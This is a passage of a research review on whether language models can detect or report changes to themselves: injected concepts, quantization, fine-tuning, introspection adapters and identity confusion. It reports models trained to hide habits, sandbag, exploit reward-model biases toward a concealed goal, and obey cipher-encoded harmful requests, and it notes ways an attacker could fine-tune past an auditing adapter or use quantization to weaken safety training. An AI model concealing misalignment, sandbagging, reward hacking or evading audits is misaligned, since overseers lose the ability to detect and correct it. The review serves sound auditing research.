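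A deployed model does not normally get a warning that someone may be altering its activations, so Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment. It answered "yes" 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one, but only 2 of the 50 replies under injection suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. So most of the 20% success rate in trials where the model was told about the experiment seems to depend on telling it what to look for.

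### How the network arrives at "yes"

Macar, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in open-weight models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey is a co-author, so the work is not fully independent. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The model detected an injection in about 39% of trials, including those where it named the wrong concept, again without false alarms.

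The researchers broke the network's activity down into features, recurring patterns that each respond to a particular kind of content. They found two groups that affect the answer. Features in the first group, called gates, push the answer towards "No" and are most active when there is no injection. The second group, the evidence carriers, consists of hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers. Each becomes more active when an injection shifts the activations in a particular direction. Together they suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes".

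To test this account, Macar and colleagues reset the gates during injection trials to the values they have without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injection trials into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. Someone who can edit the right features can therefore cause false reports or suppress correct ones.

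Naming the injected concept mostly involves other parts of the network. The researchers made the model start its reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and then checked whether it named the right concept. Resetting the gates lowered its score only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Macar and colleagues also cite work by Lederman and Mahowald, who found that models could often tell that something had happened but made up what it was.

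This ability comes from the later stages of training. About 40% of the time, the base version of Gemma, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, claimed to detect a thought, whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B's developers have released a checkpoint from each stage of training, and its false alarms fell to almost zero only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, not after the earlier fine-tuning on example replies. Macar and colleagues saw the same pattern in small training runs of their own, but they did not find out why preference training produces the ability.

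Assistant training also seems to suppress some true reports. Models learn to refuse harmful requests, and researchers can remove much of this behaviour by deleting a single direction from the activations. At a lower injection strength, deleting this direction raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues trained one small vector and added it permanently to the network. This raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts absent from the vector's training, with no false alarms. Gemma evidently had usable information about many injections that it would otherwise have failed to report.

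Developers can also train models to detect changes to their processing. One such change is steering, which means adding vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Macar and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect steering, reaching a detection rate of up to 95.5%. These models named 71.2% of concepts that they had not seen in training and gave no false alarms. The training also weakened their refusal of harmful requests. These results show that a model can learn to report steering reliably, but not that models do so without such training.

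### Altered activations or an odd prompt

Singh and colleagues object that these experiments do not show what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, the activations are unusual whenever he has injected something and normal otherwise, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would score the same as one that could detect tampering.

To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials with a strange prompt but unaltered activations. In these trials, the user's message began with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X", followed by the usual explanation of the experiment. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had to choose between an injected thought and no intervention, they reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting some injected thoughts with very few false alarms on ordinary trials. But both also classified many of the strange prompts as injected thoughts.

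That might partly reflect the options the models were given. The instruction does impose a concept on the model, and "injected thought" was the closest option. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, interference through the text, but the models still could not tell the cases apart. Llama performed near chance and chose "injected thought" disproportionately often, while Qwen strongly preferred "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three.

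Another of Lindsey's experiments only partly answers the objection. He injected a concept, such as bread, while models processed the words of an unrelated sentence. A model could repeat the sentence exactly when asked to, and could often name bread when asked which word it was thinking about. All the models did this well above chance, so they were not mistaking the injection for text in the prompt. But each question told the model which kind of content to report. The models in Singh and colleagues' study had to work out where an oddity came from, which is harder and closer to what a deployed model would have to do.

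The gates and evidence carriers do not settle the question either, because an unusual prompt might suppress the same gates. Researchers could check this by measuring the gates while the model reads "You are obsessed with X". Lindsey himself suggests the explanation may be an anomaly detector that responds when activations differ from what would be expected in that context. This would fit Singh and colleagues' results well, since the models would recognize an anomaly at least some of the time but would not be able to attribute it to its source.

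Singh and colleagues want evidence of more than reliable detection before they call it introspection. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size, which could detect interventions without representing anything about its own processing. A developer might be happy with such an alarm if ordinary inputs did not set it off, but in these tests they did. A user could trigger the alarm with one sentence, and a developer investigating it would not know whether to examine the conversation or the network. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, because only Anthropic can alter its activations, and they accept that models could probably learn to tell whether an input or an intervention was the cause.

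### Lowering the precision of the weights

Injected vectors disappear when the researcher stops adding them, but a user who asks whether a model has changed usually means a lasting alteration made before the conversation began. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata studied one such alteration, quantization, in *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026). Anosognosia is a neurological condition in which patients do not recognise their own impairment.

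A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values. Quantization rounds weights to far fewer, 256 at 8 bits or 16 at 4 bits, usually with a separate scale for each group of weights. Izawa and colleagues quantized Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B using three methods. Round-to-nearest (RTN) rounds directly, while GPTQ and AWQ use sample texts to adjust the quantization. They also varied the group size for GPTQ.

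They then asked each version whether anyone had modified it internally, whether its weights were quantized, and whether the weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question came in 240 wordings, with the order of the options varied, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. For the first two questions, they told the models that the chance of an alteration was 50%.

The models' answers did not reliably indicate their precision. The 8-bit models answered much like the 16-bit originals. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B said more often that it was quantized, but Llama and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and results varied a lot with the quantization method. Izawa and colleagues attribute the shifts to damaged performance, not to awareness of the damage. Letting a model answer an ordinary question first, so that it could see a sample of its own writing, did not consistently improve results. By contrast, human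 patients can regain awareness of their impairment by watching a video of themselves.

The models often had little impairment to notice. Most of the 8-bit models scored within half a point of the originals on two standard benchmarks. But Qwen3-32B lost 43.3 points on one of them, MMLU-Pro, when the researchers quantized it to 4 bits with round-to-nearest (RTN). Its self-reports, averaged over the quantization methods, were still largely the same.

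### Where the trace is

Izawa and colleagues next tested whether the models' replies or activations contained information about their precision. They gave the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions the same 3,000 questions and trained probes to tell the versions apart from either the replies or the activations. To probe the replies, they had the unquantized model read each one and used the resulting activations. They also fine-tuned the unquantized model to judge precision from text. The table includes a later experiment with an adapter.

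| What made the judgement | What it had to go on | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | One reply | Below 40% | 33% |
| Probe | Activations at the last word of the prompt | Nearly 100% in early and middle layers | 33% |
| Fine-tuned 16-bit model | One reply | 35–39% | 33% |
| Fine-tuned 16-bit model | Two replies, to compare | 58–64% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned 16-bit model | Three replies, one from each precision | 61–63% | 33% |
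| The quantized models with a trained adapter | Their own activations, familiar quantization method | 100% | 33% |

Quantization therefore leaves a very clear trace in the activations and almost none in a single reply. The activation probe performed at chance on the input to the network's first layer, which was not quantized, and became nearly perfect right after the first quantized layer. Its accuracy fell in the last third of the network but stayed above 80%. The trace lies mainly in the direction of the activations, because a probe given only their overall size never got much above 60% accuracy.

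The probe had thousands of labelled examples from all three versions, so it could learn how they differ. A deployed model has the trace but no such examples to compare it with, so the probe's near-perfect score does not mean that the activations would look abnormal to the model itself.

The text results also show how much a comparison helps. Even after training, the model could hardly judge the precision of a single reply. With replies from all three versions side by side, it picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time, although it still confused the 8-bit and 16-bit ones. The 4-bit writing was recognisably worse only when compared with the other samples. A user who had saved last month's replies could make this kind of comparison, but the model in a new chat could not.

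### An adapter that reads one kind of trace

The probes were separate tools, so the models still had no readout of their own. Izawa and colleagues tried to provide one by attaching the same adapter to the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of a model and training it to give the correct precision when asked. This approach builds on adapters trained to make models describe their learned behaviour. All three versions received the same text, including sample replies that always came from the 16-bit model, so only their internal differences could indicate the right answer.

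Training minimised the average of −log π(y_p | x, W_p, θ_A) over the three versions, where x is the question, W_p the fixed weights at precision p, θ_A the adapter's weights and y_p the correct answer. Since x and θ_A are the same for all three versions, the correct answers can differ only because the fixed weights differ.

Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and ended at 100%, including on wordings the researchers had kept out of training. For Qwen3-8B and Llama, they repeated the training with three identical 16-bit models labelled as 16-, 8- and 4-bit. Accuracy stayed at chance, as it should if the adapter depends on real differences in the weights. A short training run was therefore enough for the models to report this one alteration accurately.

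The adapter was trained on GPTQ with 128 weights per group, and it failed on almost every other quantization setup. When Izawa and colleagues attached it to 8-bit models made with AWQ or RTN, the models always answered "16-bit". Changing GPTQ's group size to 64 or 256 also made accuracy drop sharply. An adapter trained on both GPTQ and AWQ did not work on other methods either. Each method seems to leave its own pattern in the activations, and the adapter had learned which answer went with which pattern.

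The other questions showed a similar gap. After training, the 8- and 4-bit models were more likely to say that they were quantized or modified, but so were the 16-bit models. Some of them could now give their precision correctly, yet they could not reliably tell whether they had been quantized. In the terms used above, training had added a readout without recognition. (Strictly, the adapter is itself a modification, so a 16-bit model that carried one and said it had been modified was right, though not about its precision.)

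Attackers can exploit quantization to get around a model's safety training, so a developer might use such a readout to detect tampering. But an attacker could evade this adapter by choosing a group size absent from its training data, and the model would then give a wrong answer without indicating any uncertainty. The training also made replies to ordinary questions too short and slightly lowered benchmark scores.

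The study covers models with 8 to 32 billion weights, answering without written reasoning. Larger models, or models that can reason before answering, might do better. Quantization is also an unusual alteration because it is meant to preserve behaviour. Fine-tuning, which is meant to change behaviour, may leave a trace that is easier to describe.

### Whether a lasting alteration is harder to notice

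Some models detected injected concepts without training for the task, but none reliably detected that it was quantized. This may be because a lasting alteration leaves the model no unaltered processing to compare with. That explanation is a hypothesis, because neither Lindsey nor Izawa and colleagues tested temporary and permanent versions of the same alteration.

A concept injection leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the features that respond to unusual activations still work as training left them. Lindsey started the injection just before the question, so the model also had stored activations from earlier text that it had processed normally. Quantization removes both points of comparison. It rounds the weights in layer after layer, including those that would have to detect the change, and the model processes the whole session with the rounded weights.

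In another experiment, Lindsey placed an unrelated word, such as "bread", in the conversation as if Claude had said it, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread into the activations for the preceding text, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word didn't have this effect. Claude was apparently checking the word against its stored activations for the earlier text, so changing those activations changed its answer. In a permanently altered model, the altered weights produce all the stored activations.

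Two other differences between the studies could each explain the results, even if permanence had no effect. Lindsey searched for the layer and strength at which injections were easiest to notice, and each injection represented a meaningful concept. Rounding errors are spread across the network and don't represent any particular concept, so they may be more like the random vectors that Claude Opus 4.1 rarely reported. Opus 4.1 is also a different model from the four in the quantization study.

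A lasting alteration also does not always disable the parts of the model that would detect it. When Macar and colleagues permanently removed the refusal direction from Gemma, the gates continued to respond to injections, and detection improved. The evidence is less clear for the trained vector that they added permanently. The model still denied any injection in the control trials, although the vector was altering its activations throughout. But the vector's training had rewarded that denial, so the result provides little evidence about what a model without that training would notice.

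A fairer test would compare adding a vector midway through a conversation with adding the same vector, at the same strength, from the first word of every session. If models reported it less often in the second condition, a likely cause would be that they had no unaltered activations to compare against. Izawa and colleagues suggest training the model to memorise what its activations look like when it is unquantized, then having it report departures from that reference. But the reference would be stored in the weights, so an alteration could change it too. The developer would also have to renew it after every legitimate update, or the model would report each new checkpoint as damage.

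## Whether a model can say what fine-tuning did to it

Unlike quantization, fine-tuning can give a model a new behavior. If fine-tuning has taught a model to recommend risky investments, the model might be able to report this.

To report a change, a model has to do more than describe a current habit correctly. "I give harmful advice" is a claim about the model's present behavior alone. "I have become more harmful" compares that behavior with its earlier behavior, so it needs a baseline. A model could guess the baseline from what people write about AI assistants, which mostly describes them as helpful and harmless. If it could tell that it was giving harmful advice, it might then infer that it had changed. This inference fails if the earlier checkpoint was unusual, or if the change was too small to make the model stand out from other assistants.

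### Naming a habit learned from examples

Most work on this subject starts from an experiment in *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as writing insecure code or choosing high-risk options, without describing the habit in the training data. Afterwards, the models could often state the habit when asked, with no examples of it in the prompt. Betley and colleagues call this behavioural self-awareness.

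The self-descriptions had changed although nobody had trained them directly. That is more than Blandfort and Pawar's results would suggest, though a deliberately trained habit is more uniform than the tendencies they asked about. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's ability to say what fine-tuning did to it is unreliable without further training.

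These were reports of a state. A model that says it writes insecure code has not said that it used to write secure code.

### GPT-4.1 made harmful, then repaired

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tracks how models describe themselves through two rounds of fine-tuning. The researchers relied on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects too. They took three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) and fine-tuned each on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then tried to repair these six models by fine-tuning them on correct answers or secure code. This gave them 15 models: three originals, six fine-tuned once and six fine-tuned twice.

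Each model rated itself on six traits, such as harmless versus harmful and honest versus dishonest, in four formats. In the first three, it chose one of two words, gave a number from 0 to 10, or said how well a statement described it. In the fourth, the instructions said, for example, that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, and the researchers noted which language the model used to answer an unrelated question. They converted all the answers to a scale from 0 (fully aligned) to 1 (fully misaligned).

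The average self-rating was 0.04 for the original models, 0.53 after the harmful training and 0.19 after the repair. Vaugrante and colleagues also measured harmfulness directly, by giving every model 320 provocative prompts and having GPT-4.1 score the replies. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between measured harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. The correlation is probably this high partly because the original and damaged models differ so much that even a crude self-rating would distinguish them.

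No model reported a change in this experiment. The researchers asked each checkpoint what it was like at present, for instance "Do you consider yourself harmless or harmful?", without showing it the others' answers. They found the rise and fall by comparing the ratings. They had a baseline because they had kept the earlier checkpoints and questioned them too.

The comparison was also less accurate for individual models than the averages suggest. The table shows only the self-rating for the harmless-or-harmful trait because that trait comes closest to what the direct test measured.

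| Model and training data | Self-rating after harmful training | Self-rating after repair | Measured harm after harmful training | Measured harm after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, trivia | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Mini, trivia | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Nano, trivia | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Full, code | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Mini, code | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
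| Nano, code | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

After the repair, the trivia models rated themselves 0.14 on average, while their measured harmfulness averaged 0.43. The two scales differ, so this gap does not prove that the models underestimated themselves. The direct test counted only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, so a model that rarely gives harmful replies can still get a high harmfulness score.

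Changes in the self-ratings are more informative than their levels. The nano trivia model's self-rating fell by 0.46 during the repair, but its measured harmfulness fell by only 0.13. The mini code model rated itself slightly more harmful after the repair, although the repair had made it much less harmful. The repaired trivia models gave themselves lower harmfulness ratings than the repaired code models did (0.14 against 0.23), but were more harmful (0.43 against 0.24). A developer who relied on self-ratings to check the repair would have misjudged the smaller trivia models in particular.

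The experiment does not rule out a simple explanation for the trivia results. Those models had learned to give wrong answers to questions. The original GPT-4.1 would answer "harmless", so a model that had learned to answer incorrectly might say "harmful" without drawing on any knowledge of its behaviour. Training on correct answers would then bring back "harmless" whether or not the harmful behaviour had gone, which is roughly what happened. Researchers could test this by asking the same models neutral questions about themselves, such as which company made them, and checking whether they got those wrong too.

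This would not explain the code models, whose training data contained no false answers to questions. The full-sized one still rated itself 0.59 after the harmful training. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge a broader version of the worry, that a model may learn to call itself misaligned as one more habit, without examining itself. They also found that trivia models rated themselves most harmful when they had to choose a word and least harmful when they had to give a number.

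### Training that damages the self-description

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning can disturb whatever produces a model's answers about itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and two open models on data known to cause emergent misalignment, such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice or a taste for unpopular art. Then they asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times, grouped similar answers and checked how many mentioned the right model or company.

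An undamaged model gives much the same correct answer each time, but most of the fine-tuned models gave many different answers, few of them correct. The fine-tuned models also got worse at recognising their own writing. When shown two summaries of a news article, one their own and one by Claude, nearly all of them picked their own about half the time, no better than chance.

GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception on the identity question. It still gave its name correctly and consistently when asked in the ordinary way, so a developer who asked only that way would have seen nothing wrong. But its self-recognition had fallen, and it gave the confused answers when told to reply in the form of a Python string.

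Tagade and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly breaks up the model's usual character rather than replacing it with a coherent evil one. If so, the average self-rating of 0.53 is harder to interpret, because it could come from models that consistently rate themselves as somewhat harmful or from models whose answers about themselves have become erratic. A rating well above the original 0.04 is a useful warning in either case, but it would be an accurate self-description only in the first.

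When Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that a misaligned model had given about itself, the misalignment transferred at least as strongly as it did from the original harmful data. Training on self-reports can therefore change the behaviour they describe, as in the fixed-point problem discussed earlier.

### An adapter that describes the update

Since untrained self-descriptions are unreliable, several groups have trained models to give better ones. They treat a fine-tuned model as a sum:

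θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ

Here θ₀ is the original model's weights and τᵢ is the difference that one particular fine-tuning run made. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their method diff interpretation tuning. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune many variants of one original model, each with a known change, and write the correct description yᵢ for each.
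2. Train a single adapter A that attaches to every variant. Training minimises the average of −log P(yᵢ | q, θ₀ + τᵢ, A), where q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?"
3. Attach the finished adapter to a variant it has never met and ask the same question.

As with the adapter that read quantization, only the underlying weights differ between variants, so a correct answer has to depend on τᵢ. All the variants share θ₀, which gives the adapter a kind of baseline during training: it can learn to treat what they have in common as normal and to describe how each one differs.

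In their main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 variants of small open models. Each variant brought up a particular topic, such as American basketball, only if the user's message began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 variants and tested it on the other 100 without giving it the codes. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

The adapter averaged 4.76 on Qwen3-4B. Simply asking the fine-tuned models for their topic scored 1.21, and guessing from their replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. These are average similarity scores and do not translate directly into a share of correct answers. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code, although its training had not included that trigger. It also worked on larger updates than those in its training, but less well when fine-tuning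 had changed all of Qwen3-4B's weights.

A second adapter learned to recover a news headline from a model trained on 100 stories about the event, none of which contained the headline. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. Neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, close to the scores from asking the model without an adapter.

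The method also failed to name the secret codes. An adapter trained specifically for that got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger may be inherently harder, just as recovering a password from a scrambled copy is harder for a computer than checking a password against that copy. If they are right, a model could learn to say what it does under a hidden condition without being able to identify the condition.

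### Models with something to hide

Shenoy and colleagues extended this method to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a much wider range of behaviours. Their training set included models that gave wrong answers unless the user supplied a password, played harmful characters, followed a crude rule when choosing a house or a contractor, or misbehaved only on certain prompts. They call the result an introspection adapter. After the main training, they added a round of direct preference optimization to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

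The introspection adapter was tested on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 worrying habits, such as quietly promoting a country's interests. Every model had also been trained not to admit its habit. An AI investigator questioned each model with the help of one auditing tool and then made ten guesses about the habit. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool. The 59% figure measures the investigator and the adapter together, and allowing ten guesses makes success easier. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models also described their own habit correctly at least some of the time.

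Other tests show what sort of thing the adapter can report:

- **Encrypted requests.** Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. From the adapter's reports, a summarising program found the hidden compliance in 57.8% of runs, with five guesses per run. The reports never mentioned the cipher.
- **A hidden goal.** One model had learned to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its training, and to conceal this. With the adapter it admitted to 16 of them, compared with 2 without it. It never mentioned the goal they all served, which was to get high scores.
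- **Deliberate underperformance.** Two models from an earlier contest, in which human investigators had failed to identify them reliably, claimed to underperform in 33.0% of their responses. Models with other problems made the same claim in 15.8%.

The models with the adapter could often describe what they did, but not the cipher that triggered the behavior or the aim behind it. This is consistent with the models' failure to name secret codes in the other study, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

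An experiment by Shenoy and colleagues bears directly on whether an adapter reports a model's current state or how the model has changed. They took two AuditBench models and trained a new adapter on variants of each. The AuditBench habit was present in the original model and every variant, and was never among the behaviours the adapter learned to report. An adapter that had learned only to report differences should have left the habit out, but these adapters reported it in 8% and 10% of answers. The rates were 22% and 26% when later fine-tuning introduced the same habits, and zero without an adapter.

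So the adapter reported both changes and standing traits, but it reported changes more readily. If a model with the adapter says "I hardcode test cases", a developer therefore can't tell from that sentence whether the latest fine-tuning caused the habit. To find out, the developer would have to ask the earlier checkpoint the same question.

### Side effects that nobody intended

In all these experiments, researchers chose a behaviour and trained it into the model. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations, by contrast, wants to know what changed besides the behaviour it meant to teach, such as whether the model now refuses fewer harmful requests.

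Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied this case with 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that other people had published. They gave each version and its original 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories and had a language model score how far each reply complied. For version i and category c, the shift was

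Δeᵢ,c = e_c(θᵢ) − e_c(θ₀)

where e_c is the average compliance score, so a positive shift means that the version had become riskier. They then trained adapters to state the direction of the shift in words, as in "I became slightly riskier". Unlike the questions put to GPT-4.1, this task asks for a change.

The hardest test used versions and categories that were absent from the adapter's training data. The table shows the share of correct answers when the options were "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier".

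| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Probe on its activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Adapter that receives the difference separately | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Without help, the models did worse than random guessing. The standard adapter improved on that but did not beat always giving the same answer. The new adapter by Yoshida and colleagues did, by eight percentage points on Qwen and less than one on Gemma. On Gemma, it scored below random guessing when the three answers were weighted equally, so it was probably giving the most common answer most of the time.

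The results were better when only the version or only the category was new. On unfamiliar versions but familiar categories, the new adapter got 72.6% right on Qwen, against 64.6% for the constant answer. On familiar versions but new categories, it got 66.9%, against 43.7%. Here, the adapter may have been recognising a version that it had already learned was riskier in other ways.

The new design gives the model part of the missing baseline. In one layer of the network, the original weights W₀ turn an input x into W₀x, and fine-tuning adds an amount Δh. A standard adapter works from x alone. The new one receives W₀x and Δh as separate inputs, so it can compare what the original weights contribute with what the update adds. When the researchers gave it only the sum of the two, its score on the finer five-way version of the task (from substantially safer to substantially riskier) fell from 32.5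 to 17.5. The score again gave each answer equal weight.

At later layers, W₀x is only part of the baseline. Earlier layers have already added their own Δh, so x is no longer the input the original model would have had there, and W₀x is not quite what that model would have computed. The design also requires the fine-tuning to be stored separately from the original weights. A company that had merged the two would need its old checkpoint to separate them again.

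Unintended side effects thus seem much harder to report than habits that researchers trained in on purpose. They may also be weaker, and they varied across real fine-tuning runs, which were not designed to have a describable effect. Adapters had a clearer advantage when the models wrote longer reports. A language model compared these reports with reference descriptions of how the two models' replies differed, and the fine-tuned models did better with an adapter than without one in all six comparisons.

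### Self-knowledge or an outside instrument

When a model with an adapter correctly says "I downplay fire risks", it is unclear whether the model knows this or the adapter has detected it. There is good evidence for both explanations.

The main argument for self-knowledge is that the adapter has to add little. Shenoy and colleagues replaced their adapter with a single list of numbers, added at one layer of Qwen3-14B, and correct descriptions became 2.38 times as common. The list was the same for every fine-tuned variant and too small to hold descriptions of hundreds of behaviours, so the content of each answer must come from the fine-tuned model. An adapter of the smallest rank, at one layer, reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. They also found signs of the answer in the activations of models with no adapter. They conclude that the adapter brings out an ability the model already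 has.

However, the researchers chose what the adapter was trained to detect, and that choice influenced its reports. Adding harmless characters to the training set cut the average rate at which AuditBench models described their habits from 40.5% to 25.6%, presumably because the training biased the adapter toward harmless answers. The two underperforming models described their problem in a form copied from the training examples. They said they answered certain questions wrongly unless the user gave a password, but they did not work that way. An ordinary probe on the activations classified unintended shifts about as well as the adapters did, and a probe's output is not considered self-knowledge.

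In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) go further and train a separate reader, a complete copy of Qwen3-14B, to describe weight updates. To read an update Δθ, they add it to the reader's weights θ_R, ask a question that gives no hint about the update's content, and then remove the update. The reader never went through the training that produced the update, so in a sense it is reporting on another model's past.

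The reader rarely succeeded. With 100 attempts per update, at least one description was correct for 16% of behaviours and 2% of newly learned facts. Still, the correct description was measurably more probable with the matching update in place than with another of the same type, so the reader was detecting something specific to the update. Chen and colleagues set a harder task than the other groups did, one that included arbitrary facts, so the low figures do not show that a model describes its own update better than a separate reader does.

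The evidence fits the idea that the fine-tuned model holds information about what it learned in a form close to words, while the adapter adds the inclination to state it and assumptions about what is worth mentioning. When the model and adapter together produce a correct report, this counts as introspection in Comşa and Shanahan's lightweight sense. It is less clear whether they have an advantage over an outsider. In the hidden-topic experiment, an outsider who knew the secret code could identify the topic about as accurately as the adapter by asking the model 20 questions, but one who did not know the code had almost no chance. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters meet Binder and colleagues' standard of privileged access.

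A deployed model has no such adapter, and attaching one produces a model with different weights. The adapted model's answer may be good evidence about the deployed model, but the deployed model cannot give that answer itself. It makes sense to treat the model and adapter together as a measuring instrument and to check how often the answers are right for models whose fine-tuning is already known.

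### False reports and hidden ones

By that standard, false reports are the most serious weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to models that lacked the behaviours it had been trained on, the models still tended to claim them. The problem was worst on the original Llama, where many of the reported habits were false and came from the adapter's training set. Training an adapter only on models that have something to report does little to teach it to answer "nothing".

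Suppose one in ten of the models that a company audits underperforms on purpose, and that responses claim underperformance 33.0% of the time for those models and 15.8% of the time for the others. A single response claiming underperformance then raises the probability that a model is underperforming on purpose from 10% to about 19%. Asking again helps less than one might expect, because an adapter that produces a wrong report about a model once may well do so every time. The rates are also rough, since they come from only two underperforming models and there was no harmless model of the same kind for comparison.

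Better training may reduce the problem. Chen and colleagues gave their reader empty or random updates in a quarter of its training cases, where the target answer was that nothing had been learned. The reader quickly learned to give that answer in training. Shenoy and colleagues added narrower, yes-or-no questions to the training, and an adapted model was then right more than 90% of the time about whether it had a particular behaviour. But an auditor has to think of a behaviour before asking about it.

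A model can also give a false report by denying a habit it has. In AuditBench, two models never admitted their habits under direct questioning but did so with an adapter attached. Training them to deny the habits had changed what they said without removing the information. A model's failure to admit a habit is therefore weak evidence that it has none, though auditors may still be able to recover the information with tools such as an adapter.

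Researchers had trained those denials in, but a model might also misreport for reasons of its own. Vaugrante and colleagues warn that a model capable of deception could selectively hide its misalignment even if it was able to detect it. This would be hard to spot, because such a model would rate itself as harmless while still behaving harmfully. Their repaired trivia models did the same, although nothing suggests that they were hiding anything. Only the direct test of their behaviour showed that their self-ratings were too optimistic.

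An adapter makes concealment harder but probably not impossible. AuditBench's models were trained to resist questioning, but not to defeat this adapter. Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapters, so other researchers can use them on any compatible version of the same models. Someone who wanted to hide a harmful behaviour in such a version could also attach the adapter and keep fine-tuning until the model no longer reported it.

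## What a model can know of its own training history

With an adapter attached, a model could report that it hardcodes test cases, but nobody could tell from the report whether it had learned to do so in the latest fine-tuning. Users who ask about a model's past mostly want to know who made it, when its training data end, which stages of training it went through, or why it now behaves as it does. The table shows what each source of self-knowledge could contribute to the answers.

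| Question | Testimony (what others have written) | The model's own outputs | Its internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made me? | Enough, if the developer supplied the name | Useful only beside samples from other models | No known trace that names a developer |
| When do my data end? | Enough, if the stated date is right | The latest events it can describe give an earliest possible date | May separate familiar from unfamiliar material |
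| Which stages did I go through? | Training reports, if the model has seen them | Very little | Some traces of order, if the model can read them |
| Why do I behave like this? | The developer's account of the training | They show the habit but not its cause | At best, the present mechanism |

### Names learned from other people's text

A developer can teach a model its name through the system prompt or training. Otherwise, the model may give the wrong name, as in the Google developer forum thread *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*. A user of Google's programming tool Antigravity had selected Claude Opus, but the model called itself Claude Sonnet 4. According to the reply, models often guess who they are from their training data unless the instructions name the version. The person replying had just asked the same question and got the answer "I'm Antigravity".

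Models that misidentified themselves first attracted attention because people suspected copying. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, and critics wondered whether it was ChatGPT under another label. iFlytek blamed training data that many companies use. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found identity confusion in seven. They also compared the models' outputs, which differed too much for one model to be a relabelled copy of another, and concluded that the models were hallucinating. The comparison is good evidence against shared weights, but weaker evidence against a model having trained on some of ChatGPT's replies, because such training need not make it write like ChatGPT.

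Newer models still often misidentify themselves. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 of them "What model are you?" ten times each. Only 8.0% of the 250 answers named the exact model, all of them from Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax-M3. Another 56.4% were correct but incomplete, and most of these gave only the company or model family. The other 35.6% were wrong, including the 25.2% of all answers that named another company's model. Consistent answers were not necessarily correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself GPT-4o mini all ten times, and Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5 all ten times.

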